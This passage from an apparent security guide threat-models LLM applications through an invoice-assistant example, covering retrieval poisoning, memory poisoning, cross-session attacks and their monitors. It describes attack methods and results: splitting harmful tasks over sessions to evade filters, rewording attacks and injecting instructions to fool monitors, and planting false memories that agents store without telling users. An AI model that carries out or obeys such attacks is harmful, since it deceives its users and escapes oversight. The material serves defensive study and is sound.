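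The user can still drop the latest turns and send back an older history with valid tags, for instance to remove a refusal and try again. To prevent this, the server must also store the latest tag for each session, which takes far less space than storing the whole conversation.

A valid tag proves that the server signed this exact text, in this position and under this role, but not that the text is true or safe. In the invoice assistant, the tool runner fetches the supplier's email and the server signs it. The email's false sentence about forwarding invoices then passes verification because nobody has altered it since it arrived. If the model repeats the claim in its answer to the clerk, the server signs that too, as a genuine assistant turn. A fake exchange hidden inside a real user message also passes, because the user did send that message.

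An attacker can use the conversation history without changing it. The attacker in *ContextLure* (2026) can read earlier turns but not change them, and gets only one injection. The injection mentions real details from the conversation to appear relevant. Suppliers already know part of the history because they wrote some of the emails in it.

Signing also protects only those who control where signatures are checked. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the check. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the check into the model, but that would require changing the model's architecture. For a hosted application, the natural place to check signatures is its own server, before the prompt builder uses the history. The server can then reject forged turns from a browser while still letting the developer add synthetic turns.

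### Mixed-up sessions and customers

Even an entirely genuine conversation history can reach the wrong person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, call this cross-context disclosure and attribute it to cache-key collisions, reuse of stale context, and shared memory pools.

A cache stores the result of earlier work under a key so that the application doesn't have to repeat it. Suppose the invoice assistant's developer sells it to several companies and caches search results under the text of the query alone. Two clerks at different companies who ask for "the latest price list" would share a key, and the second would receive the first company's prices. The key has to include everything that affects who may see the result, which here means at least the company and the clerk's access rights. Stale context is a similar error,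 in which old data remains when it should have been cleared, for example when a server process begins a new session with the last session's messages still in place.

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI said the cause was a bug in the open-source library that connected its servers to a cache. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in a shared connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. This usually produced an error, but if the data was of the expected type, the server passed it to the wrong user. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI's response included adding a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

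In that case the stray text appeared on a screen, where people could notice it. Even without an attacker, the same error in a prompt builder would put one customer's messages into another customer's context window, and the model might use them in an answer without anyone seeing where they came from. Signatures help only if the tag covers the customer and session and the prompt builder checks both. An application that uses histories stored by the provider has to check that each conversation ID belongs to the current user, because a valid ID attached to the wrong user would load someone else's entire conversation.

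### Compaction

Compaction saves space by replacing the conversation history with a model's summary, but it also changes the information the application has about the text. OpenAI offers compaction as an operation that developers can call.

Before compaction, the transcript holds the supplier's email as a tool message, with the sender's address, and the clerk's own requests as user messages. The summarising model condenses all of this into a paragraph that might include "the clerk prefers outgoing invoices forwarded to the following address". The summary omits the email, its role marker and its sender, leaving only a statement by the application's own model. A signature on the summary would be valid, and a developer may well place the summary among the instructions, because the assistant needs it to continue the task.

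This can happen even if the summarising model follows no instructions in the email, because repeating the false claim without its source is enough, and that is an ordinary flaw in a summary. A careful summary would attribute the claim to the supplier, but the prompt builder could not verify that attribution once the original was gone.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes the same loss of origin for confidential data and calls it semantic laundering. In its example, a secret from a configuration file becomes neutral prose in a weekly digest, and a later session sends the digest out as an attachment to a status update. Nothing attached to the digest shows that it contains protected material. In the same way, a summary can make a stranger's text look like the application's own.

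A cautious rule is to rate a context window by its least trusted source. Under this rule, a summary should inherit the lowest trust of anything it summarises, so one email would lower the rating of the whole summary, including the clerk's real instructions. The application can avoid this by keeping the clerk's messages word for word and summarising outside text separately. If the memory writer later reads the summary, the entries it saves to long-term memory can also lack a record of where their content came from.

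### Attacks spread over many sessions

Many applications use a filter that judges each message or session by itself. An attacker can defeat such a filter by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this helps. They divided two tasks, building a phishing kit and making an incendiary device, into steps and gave them to nine models. They counted an attempt as successful if the combined output met at least half of a list of requirements. The average success rate was 18.7% when they submitted all the steps in one prompt, 26% over several turns of one conversation and 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. Refusals also became less common. Success didn't rise meaningfully against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

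On a test set of 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session alone was right in 96.2% of its alarms but caught only 44.6% of attacks. Isak and Dressman's own detector, Magnet, caught 75.0%. It checks each session's output against an expert's list of harmful capabilities, such as a page that captures passwords, and records a one or a zero for each. It then combines the records of all the user's sessions:

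V = v(1) ∨ v(2) ∨ … ∨ v(n),

where ∨ sets an entry to one if any session did. Magnet raises an alarm when V contains enough of the parts of a known attack. Harmless sessions add nothing to V and cannot erase earlier evidence. The method works only for attacks that an expert has broken down beforehand, and only if the attacker keeps the same user ID. Isak and Dressman also left out applications with long-term memory.

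*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a monitor designed to catch attackers who use many accounts. It groups similar requests from all users and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. The gain was useful but modest, and it was larger when there was less harmless traffic.

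Giving the monitor all the text does not solve the problem. Azarafrooz compared three ways of presenting the same traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.6: one session at a time, the whole log at once, or 50 selected fragments. The tests included 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resembled attacks. A second model then reworded the attacks, keeping details such as web addresses and file names, until as many sessions as possible passed the one-session check.

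| What the monitor read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary scenarios | False alarms, attack-like scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The monitor missed attacks even though the whole log fitted easily into its context window. The harmless bulk of the log and the attacks' innocent wording were enough to hide them. Selecting fragments worked best, but the attacks were reworded to evade the one-session check, and an attacker who targeted the selection method might evade it more often. The test used only 26 attacks from one benchmark, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact rates.

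In most of these experiments the attacker is the user. Pooling evidence by user would not find a supplier who spreads a false claim over several emails, because those emails all reach the invoice assistant through the innocent clerk's sessions. The monitor would have to group messages by sender as well, and a supplier with several addresses could still evade the monitor.

Injection attacks can also target a monitor that reads conversations. Azarafrooz describes messages that look harmless separately but form an instruction to the reviewing model once they are joined in the log. He also describes a final session that contains a request to dismiss the earlier ones as an authorised drill. When testers used faked approvals and classifier results to attack the monitor built by Brown and colleagues, it caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%). The data flow diagram should therefore show the monitor as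 another process that reads untrusted text, with a trust boundary in front of it.

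## Retrieved documents and the index behind them

Suppliers wrote some of the documents in the invoice assistant's index. A supplier's text goes through six steps to get from the document to the context window, and the first four may happen months before the clerk asks a question. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### From document to context window

| Step | What happens | Who can supply or alter the data | Usual check |
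|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | The application collects a document and extracts its text | The author, and anyone who can edit the source | File type, malware, sometimes hidden text |
| Splitting | It cuts the text into passages | The author, through layout and length | Size only |
| Embedding | A model turns each passage into a list of numbers | The author, through wording | None |
| Indexing | The application stores passages, numbers and metadata | Anyone who can write to the index | Login, and permission settings if the developer added them |
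| Ranking | A search picks the k passages closest to the question | The person asking, and every author in the index | Access rights |
| Insertion | The prompt builder copies the passages into the context window | The prompt builder's developer | Total length |

Outsiders usually insert content at ingestion. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages as routes into public collections, and company wikis and third-party imports as routes into private ones. For the invoice assistant, someone only has to file a supplier's attachment. Checks at this step mostly cover the form of the text. For example, the test pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) can remove content hidden from human readers and replace look-alike characters, but neither measure shows whether a visible sentence is true.

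Splitting documents into passages can help or hinder an attacker. *Confundo* (2026) points out that small passages are more likely to cut a poisoned text in two, while large ones dilute it. But splitting can help the attacker by separating a claim from its correction. If a colleague files a note that an account number is fraudulent, the number may end up in one passage and the warning in another.

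The embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, which are lists of numbers. Many systems also keep a keyword index, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as better for exact matches such as ID numbers. When the clerk asks a question, the application embeds it too and ranks the passages by similarity. Passages rank high if they resemble the question, regardless of who wrote them or whether they are true. In the version of the invoice assistant described earlier, the prompt builder then puts the passages in the user message, so the model receives a supplier's text in the same role as the clerk's question.

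There are therefore two trust boundaries, one where a document enters the index and one where a passage enters the context window. A check at the first does not replace a check at the second, because at ingestion nobody knows which question the passage will answer, who will ask it or what other passages will appear beside it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, describe poisoned passages that produce the attacker's answer only when the model combines them with genuine ones, so a filter that checks documents one at a time examines only part of the attack.

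### The attacker's two conditions

A poisoned passage has to meet two conditions. It must rank among the top k for the target question, and the model must repeat it or act on it once it is in the context window. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived both and called them the retrieval condition and the generation condition. If the model would not give the false answer anyway,

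P(success) = P(passage in top k) × P(model follows it | passage in top k).

Suppose the clerk asks which bank account a supplier uses, and k = 3, so the three highest-ranked passages enter the context window. Someone who controls the supplier's mailbox has sent the company a document with a false account number. The usual measure of similarity between a question q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. The scores below are invented.

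| Passage | Score | Rank with a plain false passage | Rank with a reworded one | Rank with three reworded ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, payment clause | 0.82 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Latest genuine invoice | 0.78 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Supplier's contact sheet | 0.61 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| False number in a delivery notice | 0.58 | 4 | | |
| False number, worded like the question | 0.86 | | 1 | 1 |
| Second variant | 0.84 | | | 2 |
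| Third variant | 0.83 | | | 3 |

The delivery notice is in the index, but its retrieval score is 0.03 too low for it to enter the context window, so it has no effect on this answer. The reworded passage does enter, and the model has to choose between one passage with a false account number and two genuine passages. If the attacker uses three variants, they fill every place, and the context contains no evidence against the false number.

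To be retrieved, a planted passage must outscore the k-th best genuine passage, whose score depends on the question and on how much the index holds about it. This may explain why attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) succeeded less often as researchers added relevant text to the collection. Raising k to 4 would give the model more genuine evidence, but it would also let in the delivery notice.

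### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues gave each poisoned text two parts, one for each condition. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker cannot read the document collection or query either the search system or the language model. The first part is then the target question itself, since no other text is more similar to it, and the second is a short false passage written by a language model.

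They added five such texts for each of 100 questions to a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. With k = 5, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. They also tested each part alone:

| Text added | Share of the five places it filled | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

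Five poisoned texts can fill all five places, as in the last column of the worked example, so the 97% success rate is little evidence of how a model handles conflicting texts. Zou and colleagues therefore varied the number of poisoned texts among the five. The attack succeeded 48% of the time with one, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

The attack is also hard to notice, and a routine test of answer quality would probably miss it. Among 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, the search returned a poisoned text for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed.

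Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%, and removing duplicate texts had no effect because the poisoned texts all differed. A filter for unnatural language failed because a language model had written the poisoned texts fluently. When the search returned 50 passages, about a tenth of them poisoned, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA, a second set of questions.

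### Newer models and other ways of searching

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, ran a more realistic test with GPT-5-mini, one poisoned document per question and k = 10. The test used 921 questions for which the search also found a correct passage. A plain false passage reached the top ten for 61.5% of the questions, and when it did, the model gave the false answer 52.1% of the time. The overall success rate was 32.8%, slightly above the 32.0% obtained by multiplying these two rates, because the model sometimes gave the false answer without having seen the passage.

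Korn also tested an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), in which the poisoned passage opens with the question and dismisses the correct answer as outdated. The passage reached the context window almost every time, and the attack succeeded for 83.0% of questions. Most of the gain came from the wording rather than the better ranking. If every plain passage had reached the top ten and worked as often as those that did, success would have risen only to about 52%.

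| Design | Plain false passage | Adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Agent that chooses its own searches | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| Recursive model that reads about 2,600 passages | 18.7% | 27.0% |

All three designs answered about 92% of the questions correctly without poison, so the differences under attack reflect how well they resist poisoning. Korn could not tell whether the recursive model did best because it compares passages by running code or because thousands of genuine passages outnumber the false one. A fourth design, in which several copies of the model debate the evidence, did worse and gave no usable answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack.

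Results also varied among other models in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), where attacks succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios against GPT-5.3, 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. Claude produced a safety violation in only one scenario, compared with five for GPT-5.3, so the ranking of these two models depends on which harm is counted. Their difference of two successful attacks is also weak evidence with only 15 scenarios.

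Some systems search a knowledge graph instead of a flat list of passages. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, a language model reads the documents, extracts entities and the relations between them, and writes summaries of groups of related entities. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the PoisonedRAG attack is less effective against this design. On one set of questions, its success rate fell from 88.4% with ordinary retrieval to 57.6% with GraphRAG, counting any wrong answer as a success. The extracting model may leave out the false claim, and the search favours entities with many connections, while a newly invented entity has few.

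An attacker who knows about the graph can target the relations instead. Liang and colleagues injected false relations that several questions depended on and added invented entities to support them, which raised the attack's success rate to 89.2% on the same questions. Each poisoned relation affected two or three questions on average. In the invoice assistant, a false statement that several suppliers belong to one group could affect the answers about all of them. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports an attack that cut a graph system's accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the text.

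The threat model diagram for such a system needs to include the graph builder as another process, because it reads outside text and writes new text from it. Its summaries can mix a supplier's claims with the company's own records, which obscures where each statement came from, as compaction does in conversation history.

### False facts and planted instructions

The attacks described so far plant false facts, but a document can also contain instructions, and the two differ in how easily they meet each condition. A false statement about a supplier's account resembles a question about that account, whereas an instruction to send files elsewhere resembles little that the clerk would ask.

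In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted instructions would be retrieved from 11 document collections. Ordinary planted instructions never reached the top results. Many earlier studies had avoided this problem by placing the malicious text directly in the context window or having the user ask for the latest email. Chang and colleagues then repeatedly queried the embedding model to find a short string of words to put in front of each instruction. With these strings added, the instructions were retrieved for nearly 100% of the target questions across eight embedding models, at a cost as low as $0.21 per question.

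In one test of a multi-agent system, the user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic. In over 80% of trials, one poisoned email among many genuine ones led GPT-4o to send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to servers. The real EchoLeak attack also started with a poisoned email and extracted data without any action by the user. To attack the invoice assistant, someone would have to guess roughly what the clerk will ask and which embedding model the company uses. Suppliers can often guess the question because accounts departments ask about the same few things.

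A filter that looks for instructions may stop this kind of email but still let false facts through. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a checker that reliably blocks planted instructions but has difficulty with swapped names and values. A false account number looks just like a real one, so the application can detect it only by comparing it with a record the supplier cannot edit, such as the company's own list of verified accounts.

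### How much the defences achieve

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, screened documents at ingestion, reranked passages by how far the system trusted them, and compared the answers of three models from different companies. With these checks, the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG texts fell from 79% to 1%.

Mohanty and colleagues then changed only the formatting of the poisoned documents. All 500 test documents passed the ingestion check, and the attack's success rate rose to 62%, compared with 56% against a system with no defence. The later checks failed together because they all relied on the same retrieved passages. In one test, the three models agreed 96% of the time while the attack succeeded in almost every case. The researchers had predicted that their checks would hold as long as less than half of the retrieved text was poisoned, but on the main set of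 questions the limit was about 21%. They consider an earlier defence, RobustRAG, more principled. It has the model answer from each passage separately before combining the answers, which limits how much any one passage can affect the final answer.

Success rates can also misrepresent a defence. Dahal and Xiong compared answers with and without each defence, using Llama 3 8B and 100 questions from each of two sets. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, a prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised its endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61%. In the same test, the false answer's words appeared in 60 of the 100 answers with or without TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and resolves conflicts among them. But when a second model judged whether the answers endorsed the false claim, TrustRAG reduced the count from 35 to 11, because many of the defended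 answers mentioned the claim only to question it.

Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector based on the passages' similarity scores. It caught 59 of 60 attacker-chosen answers when the context held one poisoned passage and none when it held five. Under the usual definition, a refusal counts as a failed attack, so a defence can appear nearly perfect by refusing most questions. A team comparing defences should therefore ask for the share of refusals, the accuracy when no passages are poisoned, and a result against an attacker who knows the defence.

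### Whose access rights the search uses

The index can also disclose documents to people who should not see them. An application normally builds its index with its own access rights, which may cover every file in the department. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the search may then run without information about who is asking. If so, the application is again a confused deputy, even though nobody has planted anything. The clerk could ask about a colleague's salary and receive a passage from a file the clerk has no right to open.

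*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes the usual remedies: permission metadata on each passage, a separate index for each group of users, or a gateway that authorises requests outside the database. A metadata filter can run before or after ranking. Suppose the system retrieves the top three passages (k = 3) and the clerk isn't allowed to read two of them. Filtering after ranking leaves one passage, and a bug in the filter exposes the other two. If the filter runs first, the system ranks only passages the clerk is allowed to read.

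The same choice matters when several companies share an index. In a simulation of 1,000 queries, *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) found that filtering in the application's code leaked another customer's data in 0.2% of cases, while filtering each row inside the database leaked none. The simulation included deliberate filter bugs, so the 0.2% does not estimate how often real systems leak. A developer can measure a real system's rate by requesting one customer's documents while logged in as another. *Securing the Agent* (2026) uses 300 such probes and measures the share that return at least one forbidden passage.

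Permissions can change after indexing. If a colleague moves to another department, the source system may block access at once while the index still holds the old permissions. The index can also lag when suspected poisoned documents are removed. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) tested a small database, Milvus Lite, immediately after marking items as withdrawn. A filter inside the index still returned them in about 29–48% of probes, whereas a check after the search let none through. Because filtering before ranking can miss recent changes, the prompt builder should check current permissions again when it inserts documents into the prompt.

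The experiment also shows why each passage needs a record of its source document. Withdrawing everything from the same source removed all the poisoned content, but with about 83% collateral removal. Withdrawing by batch reduced collateral removal to about 43%, and tracing individual items reduced it to zero.

Filters on search results do not protect the stored vectors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 2023 research in which Morris and colleagues recovered most of a text from its vector, so anyone who can read the vector store can effectively read the documents. The vector store therefore needs the same login, encryption and audit controls as the original files.

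Even a correct check of the clerk's rights may not be enough, because the invoice assistant also writes to suppliers. The clerk may read a competitor's price list, but a supplier who receives the assistant's reply may not. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) uses an email assistant that drafts replies to various senders as one of its two main scenarios. For an outgoing email, a safe rule is to admit only passages that everyone involved may read:

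allowed passages = rights(clerk) ∩ rights(recipient 1) ∩ … ∩ rights(recipient n).

If the assistant has already used the price list to answer the clerk in the same session, the list's contents are in the conversation history, and filtering the next search will not remove them. The assistant would have to draft the reply in a fresh context window.

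## How outside text gets written into long-term memory

The application itself selects what to save in long-term memory, whereas a supplier's document enters the index because someone files it. In the invoice assistant, the memory writer selects what to save at the end of each session.

The memory writer is what Dash and colleagues call the write function. It updates the store that the retrieval function later searches, and its input includes the supplier's email as well as the clerk's requests.

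### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. In the explicit-instruction channel, a sentence in the context specifies the entry, while in the other three a model determines what to store.

| Channel | What triggers the write | Who decides the content | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A sentence asking the agent to remember something | Whoever wrote the sentence | Whether the user wrote it |
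| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any content the agent reads while working | The model, applying the developer's policy | Whether this source may supply such an entry |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model, summarising as the compaction prompt directs | Which parts of the history came from outsiders |
| Experience turned into a procedure | A completed task, a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user | The model, judging that the steps are worth reusing | Whether every step was legitimate |

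Applications need the explicit-instruction channel so that the clerk can make lasting requests, such as asking for all totals in euros. The agent stores what the request says without further reasoning. If it mistakes a sentence in a supplier's email for a request from the clerk, the supplier controls both when the agent writes to memory and what it stores.

With a standing policy, the developer uses the system prompt to tell the agent what kinds of information to save as it works. OpenClaw's policy covered relevant or important information but did not define either word. A supplier can exploit this without giving a command, because a plausible remark about the clerk's preferences fits the policy.

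Outsiders can influence when compaction happens. For example, a long email can fill the context window and trigger compaction while its own text is still there to be summarised. The invoice assistant's memory writer belongs to this channel because it runs when the session ends. Its instruction to keep whatever looks worth keeping is as vague as OpenClaw's policy.

HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can turn a completed task into a stored procedure, called a skill. If the invoice assistant could do this, and a supplier's email led it to confirm account details on an outside website before preparing a payment, it might save that step as part of its procedure for all payments, including those to other suppliers.

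The channel depends on what triggers the write, regardless of the kind of memory it creates. If the clerk asks the assistant to save a task as a procedure, the write counts as an explicit instruction. A team can therefore find the channels in its own application by listing every event that makes the code write to memory.

### Nine vulnerabilities

Dash and colleagues attribute the missing checks to nine vulnerabilities at three levels.

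| Level | Vulnerability | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model does not reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | It does not reliably know which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | The policy on what to store is vague | Standing policy |
| Prompt | The compaction prompt treats all sources alike | Compaction |
| Architecture | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to write and the store | All except procedures |
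| Architecture | All sources share one context window | All except procedures |
| Architecture | Outside text can trigger compaction by its length | Compaction |
| Architecture | Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent saves it | Procedures |
| Architecture | Self-improvement builds on a poisoned procedure | Procedures |

The last vulnerability applies only to agents like HERMES that revise their procedures after using them. HERMES treats any step that ran without an error as confirmed, so a harmful step that causes no error will survive each revision. Later steps may come to depend on it.

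Developers cannot themselves repair the two vulnerabilities in the model, but the other seven are in prompts and software they can change. Some of the nine overlap. For example, failing to inspect new procedures is the same fault as failing to check other entries, except that procedures are a more dangerous kind of memory. Dash and colleagues did not fix the vulnerabilities one at a time, so their experiments do not show how much each one contributes.

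### How often the writes succeed

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, to measure the attacks, and ran it on OpenClaw and HERMES with their default settings. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B. In each test case, the agent encounters malicious text while carrying out an ordinary task, such as handling email or running a script. A second model then compares the stored entries with the attacker's intended statement. In a later session, the user asks a related question, and the second model checks whether the agent's response follows the poisoned entry.

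The cases cover six classes of attack:

- Explicit command insertion places a command to store something in outside text.
- Conditional command insertion makes the command depend on a common reply from the user, such as agreeing to a question.
- Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim in several wordings so that the summary treats it as important.
- Policy-conformant fact injection presents a falsehood as an ordinary fact or preference, with no command.
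- False precedent insertion supplies a fabricated record of a past task that went well.
- Skill-procedure insertion adds a harmful step to a task that the agent then saves as a procedure.

Dash and colleagues call the first three strong-signal attacks because their text contains patterns a filter could recognise. The other three are weak-signal attacks, which look like legitimate content. The supplier's false remark about forwarding invoices is a policy-conformant fact injection.

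In the table, the write rate is the share of all attempts that put the attacker's content into memory. The paper's second measure, "retrieval success rate", is the share of successful writes that changed behaviour, so it measures how often the stored content is used, not just retrieved.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: write rate | OpenClaw: use rate given a write | HERMES: write rate | HERMES: use rate given a write |
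|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Salience-driven compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

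HERMES stored the attacker's content about twice as often as OpenClaw, and the difference in harm was larger. About 43% of attempts changed later behaviour in HERMES, compared with about 5% in OpenClaw. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results. For the supplier's kind of attack, the figures are about 27% for HERMES and 0.5% for OpenClaw.

Because both agents ran on the same model, the gap between them must come from the software around it. HERMES has a broader policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that an attacker's text can easily reach. It also copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always in the context window. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw loads memories only when the agent decides to search for them. HERMES's design choices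 help it with long tasks. The comparison covers only two agents, which differ in several ways at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the save policy from that of the compaction limit.

The absolute rates are less certain than the ranking, since another model might store more or less. For the email, Slack and web cases, Dash and colleagues also skipped the tool call that would normally fetch the text. They put the malicious content in a labelled block beside the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. Real emails often come without such a warning, so the benchmark may understate the risk from email.

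### Filters at the input

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on these attacks, and on 2,997 harmless examples to measure false alarms.

| Detector | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

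PromptArmor, whose guard model has 70 billion parameters, did best but missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than it flagged attacks.

Retraining on memory-poisoning examples helped only partly. After retraining, PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, caught 46.66% of weak-signal attacks, but its detection rate on strong-signal attacks fell slightly and its false-alarm rate rose to 5.33%. An adapted PromptArmor caught fewer attacks overall than the original. A detector that reads only the incoming text has little basis for identifying a false preference worded exactly like a real one. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking content when it is written to memory, based on where it came from and what the agent is authorised to store.

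### Memory that keeps everything

With some memory designs, an attacker can get text into long-term memory just by sending it to the user. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack called GhostWriter on five published designs, each with four models. The office assistant in their tests automatically passes every incoming email and calendar invitation to the memory system. The attacker's content entered memory in about 98% of attempts.

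That figure mostly reflects the automatic intake. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the text before saving it, ever lost the attacker's content. The choice of model had little effect on the write rate but more on whether poisoned entries later changed the agent's behaviour, which they did in about 60% of tests on average. ExpeL was the most resistant, with changes in 28% to 63% of tests depending on the model, because it treats memories as examples of past work rather than as established facts.

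Torres and colleagues also tested ordinary prompt-injection text from an existing benchmark. It entered memory about as often as GhostWriter's emails but changed later behaviour in at most 16.7% of tests, because later searches rarely retrieved it. GhostWriter's text, by contrast, resembles the requests it is meant to affect. Write rate alone is therefore a poor measure of danger.

Detection again depended on how the emails were worded. PromptArmor, this time with a GPT model as its guard, caught 85% of emails written as commands but only 6% of those written as false statements of fact or polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

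Torres and colleagues then added a check before the store. A model scores each proposed entry on seven points, including its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A fixed rule rejects entries that score badly, and a second model looks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first. With three of the four models, the average write rate fell to 15%, and the assistant's answers became slightly worse. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, still admitted 77% of the malicious entries. An earlier filter that judged entries only by their usefulness admitted 84% on average, understandably, because a false account number looks very useful. The tests did not include an attacker who knew how the check worked.

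### Memory that selects and rewrites

Many newer memory systems extract what seem to be the important facts from a conversation, rewrite them and discard the rest. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether this protects the store from attacks that use a trigger, a particular phrase that brings the poisoned entry back when it appears in a later request. Their write rate counts only cases where both the trigger and the harmful content reach memory.

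Selecting what to store did weaken older attacks of this type. AgentPoison, which joins an unrelated phrase to the harmful content, had a write rate of 100% in a system that stored text unchanged. In Mem0, its write rate was 57% for a personal assistant, 7% for a medical one and 1% for a financial one. Mem0 either dropped the phrase as noise, stored it separately from the harmful content, or reworded it so that it no longer worked.

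Wang and colleagues designed MemPoison to avoid all three failures. It links the trigger and the content in one coherent statement and makes the trigger resemble a proper name, because models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite text. Its write rate was 91% to 100% across three selective memory systems and three kinds of assistant. Its overall success was still 77% to 89% when another model rewrote every entry and query.

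Wang and colleagues also tested false content without a trigger, which is more relevant to the invoice assistant. The selective systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts, because a false statement about someone's preferences doesn't seem out of place or unimportant, which is what selection filters out. However, without the trigger, the systems never retrieved the entry in response to the study's test questions. The supplier has an easier task, because requests about invoices are likely to retrieve a note about invoices even without a trigger.

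The choice of model mattered when the model itself decided what to save. In a test on HERMES, four models stored the poison every time, GPT-5.4 stored it in 83% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 20%. In an earlier test, where a separate memory component decided what to save, the poison was stored in 92% of attempts with the same Claude model. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's safety training. However, the poison on HERMES was a harmful medical recommendation, and Claude might store a routine-looking note about invoices more often. The attacker also typed into the chat as a user, which the supplier cannot do.

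### One email and no visible sign

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only a supplier's access, a single email with no feedback. They also set a stricter standard for success, which required the agent to store the false memory, avoid revealing this in its reply and later act on it.

MEMGHOST is a language model trained to write such emails. During training, it tested its emails on a simulated agent and scored higher when the agent stored the false memory without mentioning it in the reply. The final tests used a real mail server, inboxes that mixed harmless and malicious messages, and 56 cases not seen in training. Some runs began when a user asked the agent to check the inbox. In others, the agent checked the inbox on a schedule and contacted the user only if something seemed to need attention. All rates below are shares of total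 attempts.

| Model and type of run | Write rate | Reply gave no sign | Use rate | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, scheduled | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4, user's request | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, scheduled | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, user's request | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, scheduled | 94.6% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% |
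| MiniMax-M2.5, user's request | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

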